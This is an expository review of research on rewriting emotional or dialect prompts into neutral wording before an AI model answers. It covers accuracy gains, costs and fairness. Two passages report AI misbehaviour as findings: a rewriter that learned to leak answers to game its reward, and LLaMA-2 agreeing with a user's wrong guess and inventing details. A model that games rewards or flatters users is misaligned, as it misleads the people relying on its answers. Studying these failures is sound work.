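Qwen-2.5-7B, one of the clearest cases, got 68.3 percent of the original MultiArith problems right without chain-of-thought prompting and 73.6 percent of the neutral versions. It scored only 66.0 percent on the paraphrases, so rewording alone doesn't account for the gain. With chain-of-thought prompting, it scored 99.0 percent on the originals and 98.7 percent on the neutral versions, so the gain disappeared. Simpler wording may help mainly when a model doesn't work through the problem step by step.

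The neutral versions are sometimes simpler. The one about Elvis has 35 words, compared with 46 in the original. In an ARC-Challenge question about using sunlight to split water, the original mentions that the oxygen will go into the environment, but the neutral version leaves this out. This makes one of the four options, that the atmosphere will be supplied with oxygen, less tempting.

A neutral version can also be clearer than the emotional one without being simpler than the original. The sad version of Emily's game has a misleading "brief surge to 33 points", but in the neutral version, as in the original, she scores 33 points in the second round. In the fearful version of the company tour, the question is about the people "trapped", which might leave out the guides, while in the neutral version it is how many people were on the tour.

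The neutralizer wasn't given either original, so it probably used the standard phrasing of school problems. In both cases it removed an ambiguity that the emotional rewrite had introduced, which could help a solver even if the emotional content was not distracting.

Other work confirms that rewording a plain problem can help. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *One Refiner to Unlock Them All*, trained a rewriter that raised solvers' average accuracy by 1.7 to 7.2 points on unemotional problems. In one rewrite, it dropped the irrelevant detail that a man works at an electronics store. But this rewriter learned from whether solvers answered correctly, while TEMPER's neutralizer learned only to reproduce the original wording. In an earlier test by Heck's group, neutralizing ordinary Wikipedia passages made three of four solvers slightly worse.

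Simplification is unlikely to be the main explanation in TEMPER. About half of the 27 gains are smaller than one point, and only three are on GSM8K, all from the two smallest solvers. On average, solvers scored more than a point lower on the neutral GSM8K versions than on the originals. If the neutralizer makes some of these problems easier, it also makes others harder, and the net effect is lower accuracy.

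### Another wording, another chance

Because broken problems are those where one wording worked and another failed, a third will often work whatever its tone. The recovery rate to expect from this alone can be written as a formula. Let p be the share of possible wordings in which a solver gets a particular problem right. If tone makes no difference and the wordings are independent, then

expected recovery rate = Σ p²(1 − p) / Σ p(1 − p)

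where the sums run over all problems. The denominator counts problems that go from right to wrong, and the numerator counts those that then go right again. Problems that the solver always or never gets right add nothing to either sum. If half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.9, the expected recovery rate is about 61 percent.

TEMPER's actual rate was 70 percent, but nobody has measured p for its problems, so we don't know how much of that rate rewording alone would produce. The wordings also aren't fully independent, because the neutralizer starts from the emotional version and can pass on a mistake that makes both versions fail.

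Several studies show that models often change their answers when only the wording changes. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on GSM8K and three other benchmarks. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question in several ways and discarded any rewording that failed an automatic equivalence check. As in TEMPER, the tested models answered without random sampling.

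Faghih and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B's most common result across all wordings of each GSM8K problem. By this measure the model scored 83.8 percent, close to its 84.9 percent on the originals, but its result changed on 10.6 percent of the problems. About 6 percent went from right to wrong, and 5 percent from wrong to right. That 5 percent is about a third of the problems the model failed in their original wording. TEMPER's broken problems should recover more often than that, because the solver has already solved each of them once.

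Even smaller edits can change many answers without changing the score much. In *perturber* (Tran, 2026), swapping easily confused words in ARC-Challenge questions hardly changed accuracy, but it changed around fifty answers for each model.

The effect of a wording can also be quite stable. *Paraphrase and Solve* (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo attempt each GSM8K problem 40 times in its original wording and 40 times as a paraphrase. The success rate rose by more than 25 percentage points for 11.7 percent of the paraphrases and fell by more than 25 points for 13 percent. The outcome on such problems depends largely on the wording, and is a matter of chance only in the sense that nobody can tell beforehand which wording will work.

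When Faghih and colleagues reworded GSM8K problems, average accuracy fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points, for strong and weak models alike. If rewording had merely shuffled right and wrong answers, the average would have stayed the same. Some of the rewordings also changed the tone, and a few may have changed the problem. Human annotators found that 92 to 98 percent of a sample kept the original meaning, so the few that didn't could explain much of the drop.

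Chance can't explain all of TEMPER's results. Overall accuracy was higher on the neutral versions than on the emotional ones, whereas lucky and unlucky changes should roughly cancel out over a whole benchmark. Rewording alone can account for a large part of the recovery rate, but the net gain needs another cause. For the small solvers, distraction is the best-supported cause, and repaired ambiguities probably contribute.

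### The missing control

The experiment lacks a second rewrite that keeps the emotion. A model would reword the angry version of each problem as thoroughly as the neutralizer does, but leave it angry. The researchers could then compare how many broken problems each rewrite recovers. If the neutral rewrites recovered 70 of 100 and the angry rewrites recovered 50, most of the recovery would come from the rewording itself, and only the extra 20 from the neutral tone or whatever came with it.

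Kang and Zwicker (2026), in *When a Larger Guidance Scale Repairs Text-to-Video Failures*, used a control like this for models that generate video. When a video doesn't match its prompt, users often raise the guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly the text influences the video. For prompts that exclude something, such as "a highway at sunset with no vehicles", raising the scale repaired 17.1 percent of the failures, while just generating the video again with a new random seed repaired 25.0 percent.

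To separate distraction from simplification, the researchers could also neutralize the original problems. A second emotional rewrite wouldn't do this, because the neutralizer could be recovering the extra 20 problems either by removing distractions or by simplifying them. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Test | Distraction | Simplification | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second emotional rewrite of broken problems | Few recover | Few recover, unless it also simplifies | About as many recover as with a neutral rewrite |
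| Neutral rewrite of the originals | No gain | Accuracy rises | Gains and losses cancel out |

Both tests should cover every problem, including those the solver already gets right, because a rewrite that corrects many wrong answers may spoil just as many right ones. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026), which evaluates attempts to rescue AI agents partway through a task, accounts for this by expressing the average effect as the rescue rate minus the harm rate.

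Dokme and colleagues already have much of the material for the first test, because the dataset uses only one of their five translators' rewrites for each problem and emotion. They could give the solvers a second rewrite that passed the same checks and see how many broken problems recover. This control would be imperfect because the translators wrote all five rewrites from the original problem. The second rewrite wouldn't inherit any mistakes from the first, but the neutralizer has to work from the first and could carry its mistakes over. The test would therefore tend to overstate how much recovery comes from rewording alone.

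## When does rewriting do more harm than good?

A neutralizer can carry over mistakes from its input and add new ones. Dokme and colleagues found changed content more often in neutralizations (2 to 3 percent) than in rewrites that added emotion (0.8 to 1.4 percent). Removing emotion may be riskier because the model has to decide which words to delete, whereas it can add emotion without changing the original words. In typical errors, the neutralizer drops a quantity word or changes what the question asks for.

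Changing one word in a prompt can change the answer. The TEMPER paper opens with an invented message from an angry student who has 70 on the first exam, "a lousy 45" on the second and a homework average of 90. Each component is worth 25 percent of the grade, and the student needs 70 overall to pass, so the score needed on the final exam is 4 × 70 − (70 + 45 + 90) = 75. If a neutralizer wrote that "these components are worth 25 percent of the grade", the final would seem to count for the other 75 percent and the answer would be about 71, although every number is still in the text. TEMPER's automatic check would catch this mistake because it looks for the word "each". It doesn't look for "overall", and without that word the student might seem to need 70 on the final itself.

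The researchers removed the neutralizer's errors before their tests, but a live filter couldn't, so those errors would reach the solver. Frontier solvers lose about 1 to 3 points to emotional wording, so the neutralizer damages about as many problems as emotional wording makes them miss.

A damaged problem doesn't always lead to a wrong answer, because the change may not affect the result or the solver may guess what the question meant. But the frontier solvers gained only 0.8 points from neutralization on GSM8K, and that gain would disappear if 2.5 percent of the rewrites were damaged and a third of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. The same damage would shrink the open-source solvers' gain from 3.9 points to about 3.1.

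A developer could have another language model compare each rewrite with the user's message and send the original message whenever the two seem to differ in meaning. Such a judge raises many false alarms. When Dokme and colleagues checked their more intense emotional rewrites, GPT-4o overturned about 54 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's objections. False alarms would be tolerable in a live filter, because the solver would just get the original wording, but every question would have to pass through a third model.

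### The break-even share

A filter that rewrites every question also rewrites the calm ones, which have nothing to gain. Let p be the share of questions that are emotional, g the number of points the filter gains on those, and c the number of points it costs on plain questions. The filter raises overall accuracy only if

p · g > (1 − p) · c, or equivalently p > c / (g + c)

Suppose the filter lowers accuracy on plain questions by 2 points (c = 2). That is roughly the loss if it damaged plain questions as often as emotional ones and every damaged question led to a wrong answer. For the open-source solvers on GSM8K, the filter raises accuracy on emotional questions by 3.9 points (g = 3.9), so it helps overall only if more than 34 percent of questions are emotional. For the frontier solvers, g is 0.8 and the threshold is 71 percent. If 300 of 1,000 questions were emotional, a frontier solver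 would gain two or three correct answers on those and lose 14 on the rest.

The value of 2 is an assumption. Nobody has measured c for TEMPER's neutralizer, because that would require neutralizing the original problems. The table shows the threshold, in percent, for several values of c, calculated from the gains without chain-of-thought prompting.

| Cost on plain questions (c) | GSM8K, open-source | GSM8K, frontier | ARC-Challenge, open-source | ARC-Challenge, frontier |
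|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 11 | 38 | 9 | 23 |
| 1 point | 20 | 56 | 17 | 37 |
| 2 points | 34 | 71 | 29 | 54 |

These thresholds are somewhat too low for a live filter, because g comes from the cleaned set of rewrites. The share p should include only questions with emotion mixed into the facts, since a complaint in its own sentence does little harm. That makes p smaller than the share of angry messages.

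### What does rewriting cost on plain questions?

The closest measurement of c in TEMPER is the paraphrase control, which lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 1.3 points for the open-source solvers and did not lower it for the frontier solvers. In the group's earlier work, neutralizing ordinary Wikipedia passages lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points for three of four solvers. These results suggest that c is more likely to be 1 point than 2, at least for small solvers.

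In *When to Vote, When to Rewrite*, Lin, Ji and colleagues (2026) had models answer each mathematics problem six times and called a problem stable if at least five of the answers agreed. The models then rewrote each problem in simpler words and solved the new version. On all three benchmarks compared, rewriting lowered accuracy on the stable problems and raised it on the unstable ones, a difference that an overall average can hide. Most school arithmetic problems are stable for a strong model, so rewriting them can lower its accuracy more than it can raise it.

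*Rewrite What Matters* (2026) counted how many correct answers each method spoiled on questions in several languages. One comparison method spoiled close to 10 percent of the questions that the solver already answered correctly and consistently. The paper's own rewriter, trained by reinforcement learning, spoiled the smallest share. This suggests that c depends a good deal on how the rewriter was trained, and TEMPER's neutralizer received no feedback from a solver.

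Rewriting can also make search results worse. Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, had a language model reword search queries for clarity and measured how high the relevant documents ranked. The score fell by 9 percent on questions about personal finance, rose by about 5 percent on pandemic research and did not change on scientific claims. One user asked whether it was possible to "transfer" stock into a retirement account. The model changed "transfer" to "rollover", and the relevant document, which used only "transfer", dropped out of the top ten. The pandemic queries improved because the model replaced names such as "2019-nCOV" with "COVID-19", the term most documents use.

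A solver depends less on a question's exact wording than a search engine does, so a loss of 9 percent is a poor guide to c for arithmetic. But many commercial systems search for documents before they answer, and a neutralizer in front of one would also change the search. It could be safer to search with the user's own words and give the neutral version only to the solver.

Rewriting text that is already plain does not always do harm. *R²Adapter* (2026) rewrites some of the questions sent to a document-search system. Accuracy rose as it rewrote a larger share of them, then levelled off. The paper concludes that selective rewriting is enough. Because accuracy did not fall, rewriting the last questions seems to have done little harm.

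### Sending only some questions to the filter

A developer can avoid most of the cost on plain questions by placing a detector before the neutralizer. The detector sends emotional questions to be rewritten and passes calm ones straight to the solver. If it catches a share t of the emotional questions and wrongly flags a share f of the plain ones, the filter helps when

p > f · c / (t · g + f · c)

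A check by Dokme and colleagues, who did not build such a system, suggests that detection might be easy. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to name the emotion in 350 texts. It often confused anger with disgust, which doesn't matter here, but it called only 3 of the 300 emotional texts neutral and only 1 of the 50 neutral texts emotional. With these rates (t = 0.99 and f = 0.02) and c = 2, the threshold on GSM8K falls from 34 to 1 percent for open-source solvers and from 71 to 5 percent for frontier solvers.

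Fifty neutral texts are too few to estimate f precisely, but even if the detector flagged 10 percent of plain questions, the frontier threshold would be 20 percent, still far below 71. A detector that needs less compute might also work. The linear probes that Dokme and colleagues trained on four solvers' hidden states separated emotional texts from all others with 99.9 percent accuracy. A developer who uses a private model through its maker's service can't see its hidden states, but could use those of a small open model instead.

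Both results come from machine-written emotional text, and real messages are likely to be harder to classify. A general-purpose classifier gave the intended emotion a probability below 0.11 in a tenth of TEMPER's own emotional versions, though it may have detected a different emotion in some of them.

A detector also can't improve the filter's effect on the questions it sends for rewriting. With a perfect detector and emotion in half of all questions, a frontier solver would gain 0.4 points on GSM8K, before subtracting losses from damaged rewrites. If those losses exceed the accuracy recovered on emotional questions, the best policy is to rewrite no questions.

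Ideally, the system would rewrite only the questions that the solver would otherwise get wrong. Most emotional questions don't need a rewrite, since solvers still answered about nine in ten correctly when they had solved the original. Kotte tried to predict which search queries a rewrite would harm by measuring how far it had moved from the words of the relevant documents. The prediction was only a little better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.59, and a live system wouldn't know which documents were relevant. On the finance questions, a gate that used this prediction to decide when to rewrite avoided nearly all the damage of rewriting everything, but it did no better than rewriting nothing. Even a perfect gate would have raised the score only from 0.50 to 0.53.

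Lin and colleagues had more success using agreement between the solver's own answers to decide when to rewrite. Their system has the solver answer a question twice and stops if the answers agree. If they differ, the solver answers twice more, and it rewrites the problem and solves the new version only if the second pair also disagrees. On GSM8K, two solvers from the Qwen3 family reached the rewriting step on only 1.5 to 2 percent of problems, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points. A weaker solver, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, reached it on about 16 percent and improved from 85.0 to 91.2 percent, although some of that gain comes from the extra attempts rather than the rewriting.

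This method would leave most calm questions alone without having to recognize emotion, but it would also miss some of the failures that a neutralizer is meant to fix. If a solver adds Elvis's two drives together every time it is given the disgust version, every answer is 234, and the system returns that answer without rewriting the question. Nobody has tried the method on emotional problems, so we don't know how often this would happen.

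### Delay and cost

The solver can't start until the neutralizer has finished, so the delay grows with the length of the message. At 50 tokens a second, a model would need about a second to write the 35-word neutral version of the Elvis problem, and up to three times as long if the rewrite failed the automatic checks twice. A user would hardly notice that delay before a page of step-by-step reasoning, but when the solver answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, the neutralizer writes far more text than the solver does.

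Rewriting can also save time. The rewriter in *Rewrite What Matters* works in several steps and makes the input slightly longer, but it had the lowest average delay of the methods compared because the models then wrote shorter outputs. A small number of questions took much longer than the rest. It is not yet clear whether calm wording shortens a solver's reasoning in the same way.

With a detector, only the flagged questions go through the neutralizer. A small classifier processes the text in one pass and generates nothing, so it adds much less delay than a rewrite. Using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the detector would add a call to a larger model for every message, including the calm ones.

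### Worry and uncertainty in medical messages

Tone doesn't affect the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, but in other tasks it may be part of the evidence, as when sarcasm hints that a passage is false. The stakes are highest in medicine, where doctors treat "the worst headache of my life" as a possible sign of bleeding in the brain. Rewriting that phrase as "a headache" would remove the severity that makes it a warning sign.

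Research on telephone helplines suggests that a caller's worry is useful information. *How parents express their worry in calls to a medical helpline* analysed 2,857 calls about children, in which parents had rated their worry before speaking to anyone. The odds of a hospital stay of at least 24 hours were 3.3 times as high when worry was high (confidence interval 1.5 to 7.2). *Self-rated worry is associated with hospital admission in out-of-hours telephone triage* (Gamst-Jensen, Christensen and colleagues, 2020) found a similar link in calls to an out-of-hours service.

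Those callers gave their worry as a rating, so the result doesn't show how well a model could read worry from their words. The interval is also wide, and many frightened parents have children who are not seriously ill. Still, a service that removes fear from a message should have some other way to record it. It could ask for a rating, as the helpline did, or tell the solver that the writer sounds frightened.

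The best argument for removing tone is that current models use it badly. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of patients' messages and asked four models, including GPT-4, for advice. The messages came from a set of cancer cases and from a Reddit forum where doctors answer questions. The researchers used Llama-3-8B to make some messages "uncertain", with hedges such as "maybe" and "kind of", and others "colorful", with exclamations and words such as "really". They also made simpler edits, such as adding typing errors or extra spaces.

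Models don't always give the same advice twice, so the researchers subtracted the changes that occurred when a model answered the original message again. The table shows the remaining changes in percentage points. The last column counts cases in which the model newly advised self-care although doctors had advised more than that.

| Change to the message | Advice on managing at home changed | Wrongly moved to self-care |
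|---|---|---|
| Colorful wording | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain wording | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |

The models more often wrongly told expressive patients to stay at home. If they treated strong language as a sign of urgency, we would expect the opposite. A neutralizer might protect these patients, but Gourabathina and colleagues didn't test one. About half of the change in advice after colorful wording also occurs after adding spaces, so much of it may be general instability, which another rewrite could trigger.

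The uncertain versions probably don't preserve the clinical content, although the researchers say their edits do. "I think I took two tablets" does not mean the same as "I took two tablets", and a careful doctor might respond to them differently. A neutralizer that deleted "I think" as nervous padding would give the solver a fact that the patient never asserted.

A comparison with human readers supports the view that models overreact to style. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 medical students with four models on the same kind of questions. The students' decisions changed less than the models' did when a message's style changed, although the students agreed with one another less often than the models did.

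Another kind of rewriting affected the students more than the models. The researchers turned written cases into simulated conversations between a patient and a doctor, then had GPT-4 summarize the patient's side. The students recommended fewer tests and referrals and more self-care when they read these versions, while the models' advice hardly changed. The new formats may have hidden some clinical details or made them less prominent. So if a nurse as well as the solver will read the neutralized message, the patient's own words should stay on the screen.

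### Dialect

Whether to rewrite is a more pressing question for dialect than for anger, because a dialect is a person's ordinary way of speaking, not a passing mood. The question matters even when the goal is only to remove anger. TEMPER's neutralizer learned to write in the style of a school exercise, so it is likely to standardize dialect as well.

Models do worse on questions in African American English. To build the ReDial benchmark, described in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of the dialect to reword 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. People wrote these versions, unlike TEMPER's emotional ones, and other speakers checked that they sounded natural. When asked directly, the models solved an average of 59.7 percent of the standard versions and 52.9 percent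 of the dialect versions.

GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2 to 71.6 percent, mostly because its accuracy on the 240 planning problems fell from 78 to 31 percent. Asking it to reason step by step reduced the overall drop from 11.6 points to 4.3. OpenAI's o1, which by default reasons before it answers, lost 2.6 points.

The researchers also told models to rephrase each problem in standard English before answering it. This generally raised accuracy on the dialect versions, but the models still did worse than on the standard versions without rephrasing. The models also wrote more text when they rephrased, so dialect speakers would pay more for a service that was still worse. Rephrasing helped on the standard versions too, which is evidence that rewriting plain text need not do harm. In this set-up, though, the model can still see the original question when it answers, so a bad rephrasing doesn't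 remove any information.

A separate neutralizer might do better if it understood the dialect better than the solver does. If it didn't, it would write its own misreading into the only text the solver sees. ReDial's creators blame some errors on constructions such as the double negative in "He don't take no breaks", which means that he takes no breaks. A neutralizer that let the two negatives cancel out would write that he does take breaks.

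The case for standardizing dialect is that it can help people now. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that models recognize matched standard and dialect texts as equivalent in meaning but handle them unequally at every stage, from splitting the text into fragments to producing the final answer. No single change to training seems likely to fix that soon. *ViDia2Std* (2026) found that converting Vietnamese dialect sentences to the standard language substantially improved a program's sentiment labels, but it also turned 80 correct labels into wrong ones, about 5 percent of the sentences. In a separate machine translation test, the paper traced 17.5 percent of the cases that got worse to conversions that changed the sentence's meaning.

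A hidden filter that rewrites prompts changes users' language without asking them, whereas ReDial's creators want people to be able to use the language they prefer instead of adapting to the model. Rewriting can also change how a model judges the writer. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) had six models label the sentiment of social media posts in the dialect and in standard English. To rule out translation errors, the researchers translated the standard version back into the dialect and kept only posts whose label stayed the same after the round trip. Depending on the model, 13 to 48 percent of these posts received a different label in standard English.

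The comparison doesn't show which label is right. Standardizing the text would correct an unfair label if the model had mistaken ordinary dialect for hostility, but it would misrepresent the writer if the dialect wording carried a feeling that the standard version lost. For arithmetic, we can check the answer to see whether the rewrite helped. For a complaint or a post about someone's life, the person who wrote it is the best judge, so a filter should at least show the writer the rewrite and let them reject it.

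An emotion detector could make this worse. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic classifiers were more likely to label African American English as negative or hateful. A detector with the same bias would send more calm questions from speakers of African American English to the neutralizer, exposing them to more of its errors. The false-alarm rate could be 2 percent overall but much higher for these speakers, so a developer would need to measure it separately for each group of users.

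## How does a neutralizer compare with other remedies?

The simplest alternative to a neutralizer is to tell the solver to ignore emotional language. Dokme and colleagues tried this with a system prompt, a standing instruction the solver receives before the user's question. They instructed the solver to focus on the math problem and "ignore any emotional, dramatic, or non-functional language". Eight solvers worked through the whole dataset with chain-of-thought prompting. The table shows how many points each lost to emotional wording, with and without the instruction, and the neutralizer's net recovery.

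| Solver | Loss without instruction | Loss with instruction | Neutralizer's net recovery (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2.3 | 0.1 | 71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.2 | 3.7 | 64 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 44 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.9 | 2.5 | 91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.2 | 3.4 | 83 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.0 | 3.4 | 125 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8 | 4.6 | 109 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 2.4 | 4.9 | 86 |

The instruction reduced the loss for two solvers, left it about the same for DeepSeek-V3 and increased it for five. On average, the loss rose from 2.5 to 3.1 points. The exception was Mistral-Small-24B, where the instruction removed almost the whole loss, while neutralization recovered 71 percent. Adding a sentence takes almost no effort, so a developer could try it before installing a filter.

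The two recovery figures above 100 percent make the gains look larger than they are. Gemma-2-9B, for example, lost 2.0 points and regained about 2.5, and Dokme and colleagues treat the extra half point as noise.

The researchers conclude that an instruction is no substitute for neutralization, but they tried only one wording. It refers to "the math problem", although 200 of the 900 problems are science questions from ARC-Challenge. If this mismatch lowered some solvers' accuracy, a better instruction might do less harm.

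The size of the loss is also an imperfect measure of how well an instruction works, because the instruction can change accuracy on the original problems too. Suppose an instruction raises a solver's accuracy from 86 to 90 percent on the original problems and from 81 to 84 percent on the emotional versions. The loss grows from 5 points to 6, even though the solver gets more emotional problems right. The comparison includes only the losses, so we can't tell whether this happened to any of the five solvers that appear to do worse.

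### Step-by-step reasoning and repeated attempts

Chain-of-thought prompting is another remedy that adds only a sentence to the prompt. TEMPER uses it as a test condition, but its results also let us compare it directly with neutralization on the same emotional problems. The table shows the average accuracy of the twelve open-source solvers, in percent.

| Benchmark | Emotional version, answer only | With neutralizer | With chain-of-thought | With both |
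|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 77.4 | 76.7 | 79.6 |
| MultiArith | 83.7 | 87.8 | 90.8 | 93.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 76.3 | 81.3 | 81.3 | 85.7 |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped about as much as neutralizing the question. On MultiArith it helped more, but most of that advantage comes from Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which did badly even on the original problems when asked only for an answer. The other ten solvers gained 2.9 points from step-by-step reasoning and 3.6 from neutralization. The ARC-Challenge comparison slightly overstates the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, because the answer-only prompt there forbade any explanation.

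Using a neutralizer and chain-of-thought prompting together keeps most of the gain from each. The neutralizer narrows the accuracy gap between plain and emotional wording, while chain-of-thought prompting leaves a gap because it raises accuracy on plain problems too. Someone who just wants more right answers has little reason to care about the gap, and can get much of the neutralizer's benefit from chain-of-thought prompting, which needs no second model but makes answers longer.

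This doesn't hold for the frontier solvers. Chain-of-thought prompting hardly changed their accuracy on emotional arithmetic problems, lowering it by 0.2 points on both GSM8K and MultiArith, and it raised their accuracy on ARC-Challenge by 1.3 points. Neutralization raised accuracy on the three benchmarks by 0.8, 0.9 and 1.7 points respectively, though a live filter would gain less because some rewrites would be faulty.

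Pooling the answers from several attempts has a similar limitation. In *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists* (2025), extra attempts raised accuracy but did not close the gap between clean and corrupted problems. In *CHOIR*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead varied the persona a model was told to adopt and combined the resulting reasoning into one prediction. This improved accuracy by an average of 19.2 percent across five demographic groups, without any training. A similar system could combine a solver's reasoning on the emotional and neutral versions of a question, which would give a faulty rewrite less influence over the answer.

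### Letting the solver clean its own input

A solver can also rewrite the question itself before answering. At Meta, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (Is Something You Might Need Too)*, tested this on LLaMA-2-70B, which was then a leading open model. Their procedure has two steps:

1. The model rewrites the user's message, keeping the useful context and the question but leaving out the user's opinions or irrelevant details.
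2. The same model answers the rewritten message without seeing the original.

This is f(g(x)) again, except that one model does both jobs and nobody has to train a neutralizer.

The test used 200 trivia prompts in which users suggested or rejected an answer. In one, the user asks which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and adds, "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." LLaMA-2 agreed and invented a history of Depp's years in the band. When it first rewrote the message without the guess, it correctly named Keanu Reeves. The table gives LLaMA-2's accuracy with each form of input.

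| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Question with the user's opinion | 62.8 |
| The same, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7 |
| Rewritten question, with the original kept alongside | 74.5 |
| Rewritten question alone | 80.3 |
| Question that never had an opinion | 82.0 |

Rewriting recovered 91 percent of the lost accuracy, compared with 46 percent for the instruction. A filter could keep the user's own words beside the rewrite to protect against lost information, but here that cut the recovery to 61 percent (middle row). Weston and Sukhbaatar argue that a model's attention spreads over everything in its input, so text can sway the answer even when the model has been told to disregard it. That would also explain why TEMPER's instruction did so little for most solvers.

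Removing the user's opinion lowers accuracy when the user is right. LLaMA-2 did better with a correct suggestion than with none, and the rewriting removed that advantage.

The same procedure helped with school arithmetic. Weston and Sukhbaatar used 100 GSM8K problems to which other researchers had added one irrelevant sentence. One problem about Mary's and Megan's candy had an added sentence about Max having 1,000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2 included the books in its equation and answered 328 instead of 25. When the added sentences were on the same topic as the problem, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant sentences did not consistently improve accuracy.

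These tasks are easier to clean than TEMPER's questions because the rewriter can delete the sentence about Max and copy the rest, whereas TEMPER's questions mix the emotion into the facts. The rewriter still sometimes made copying mistakes, such as leaving off the end of a long poem. Weston and Sukhbaatar expected stronger models to make fewer of these mistakes.

More recent work supports the approach on school arithmetic altered to resemble the messy messages that people send. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, found that such noise can reduce the accuracy of open-source models, including Llama and Qwen, while closed-source models are more robust. They then had models filter out irrelevant details and restructure the key points before solving the problem. They tried three ways of getting a model to do this:

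- Prompting, which improved performance by 2 to 12 percent.
- Fine-tuning on examples, which improved it by 4 to 13 percent.
- Reinforcement learning, which improved it by 3 to 25 percent. This kind of training rewards a model for good results instead of giving it a text to imitate.

The ranges overlap, so training doesn't guarantee more than a good prompt would achieve. The training methods also need access to the solver's weights.

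Zhang and colleagues compare a messy question to a high-entropy message, one with a lot of uncertainty that the model should reduce before reasoning. The analogy doesn't account for the fact that the model could misread the question while cleaning it, just as it might while answering.

### A rewriter that aims for the right answer

Unlike TEMPER's neutralizer, ReQueR, a rewriter built by Zhou and colleagues, learned from whether solvers answered its rewrites correctly. It is based on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers first trained it to imitate 6,144 DeepSeek-R1 rewrites that they had checked and corrected, then trained it on 2,048 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning.

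In the second stage, the rewriter produces several versions of a problem, and a solver whose weights stay fixed answers each one. Every version earns a reward:

reward = C − w · L

C is 1 if the solver's answer is correct and 0 otherwise. L is 1 if the rewrite leaks the answer, and w sets the size of the penalty for leaking. Without the penalty, the rewriter could get the maximum score by solving the problem itself and writing the answer into the question.

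To detect leaks, a third model measures how surprising the correct answer is after the original question and after the rewrite. This measure is called perplexity, or PPL. If a is the correct answer, x the original and x′ the rewrite, then L is 1 when

PPL(a | x) / PPL(a | x′) > τ

where τ is a threshold (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). In other words, the rewriter pays the penalty when its version makes the answer much easier to guess. In a run without the penalty, accuracy rose quickly at first and later declined, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the rewriter learning to leak answers.

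Training then raises the probability of versions that scored above the average for their problem. If every version succeeds or every version fails, there is nothing to learn from comparing them. ReQueR therefore switches to a stronger solver for a problem when all versions fail and to a weaker one when all succeed. The solvers are three Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

Most of the finished rewriter's gain of 1.7 to 7.2 points on unemotional benchmarks came from solver feedback. Zhou and colleagues report results after each training stage for three solvers on two benchmarks, and in all six cases imitation alone produced 27 to 32 percent of the final gain. Feedback from solvers might therefore also improve a neutralizer trained by imitation, although nobody has shown this for emotional questions.

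The two kinds of rewriter would treat the same text differently. One problem asks for the sum of all the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200. A neutralizer should leave it alone because it is already neutral. ReQueR rewrote it as the sum of an arithmetic series that starts at 102, ends at 198 and has a common difference of 3. This completes part of the solution without giving the answer. Rewarding right answers encourages such help, and it can also lead to rewrites that the user would hardly recognize.

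The reward also needs problems with known answers, so Zhou and colleagues limit ReQueR to tasks where a program can check the result. A neutralizer needs only pairs of texts that say the same thing in two tones, so in principle it could learn from complaints or medical messages, which have no single correct reply.

Some of ReQueR's benefit to weak solvers may come from the ability of its 4-billion-parameter rewriter. The main results don't include Qwen3-4B as a solver, but without rewriting Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.5 percent and Qwen3-8B averaged 63.0, so Qwen3-4B would probably score between them. Qwen3-0.6B reached 39.0 percent with the rewriter's help, so a developer would do better to put the question straight to Qwen3-4B. This objection doesn't apply to Llama-3.1-70B, which gained 3.3 points from a much smaller rewriter.

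### When a prompt replaces the trained rewriter

Zhou and colleagues compared ReQueR with simpler methods. In one, called prompted rephrasing, a model rewords and expands the question following a fixed instruction. In another, the solver reads the question twice. The table shows Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, in percent. GSM-Symbolic is a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers, and MATH-500 contains harder competition problems.

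| Method | GSM-Symbolic | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought only | 74.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Prompted rephrasing | 65.6 | 72.8 | 45.4 |
| Reading the question twice | 76.8 | 71.4 | 47.1 |
| ReQueR | 78.6 | 77.6 | 49.4 |

Prompted rephrasing lowered accuracy by 9 points on GSM-Symbolic and raised it by almost as much on MATH-500. However, only three of the seven solvers tested on MATH-500 improved, including the two with at least 70 billion parameters, while the other four lost 0.6 to 2.6 points. An untrained rewriter therefore seems unreliable, at least with a small model.

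This result is consistent with *GSM-Noise*, where prompted cleaning helped. The problems in *GSM-Noise* had noise to remove, as emotional questions do, while GSM-Symbolic's problems are already plain.

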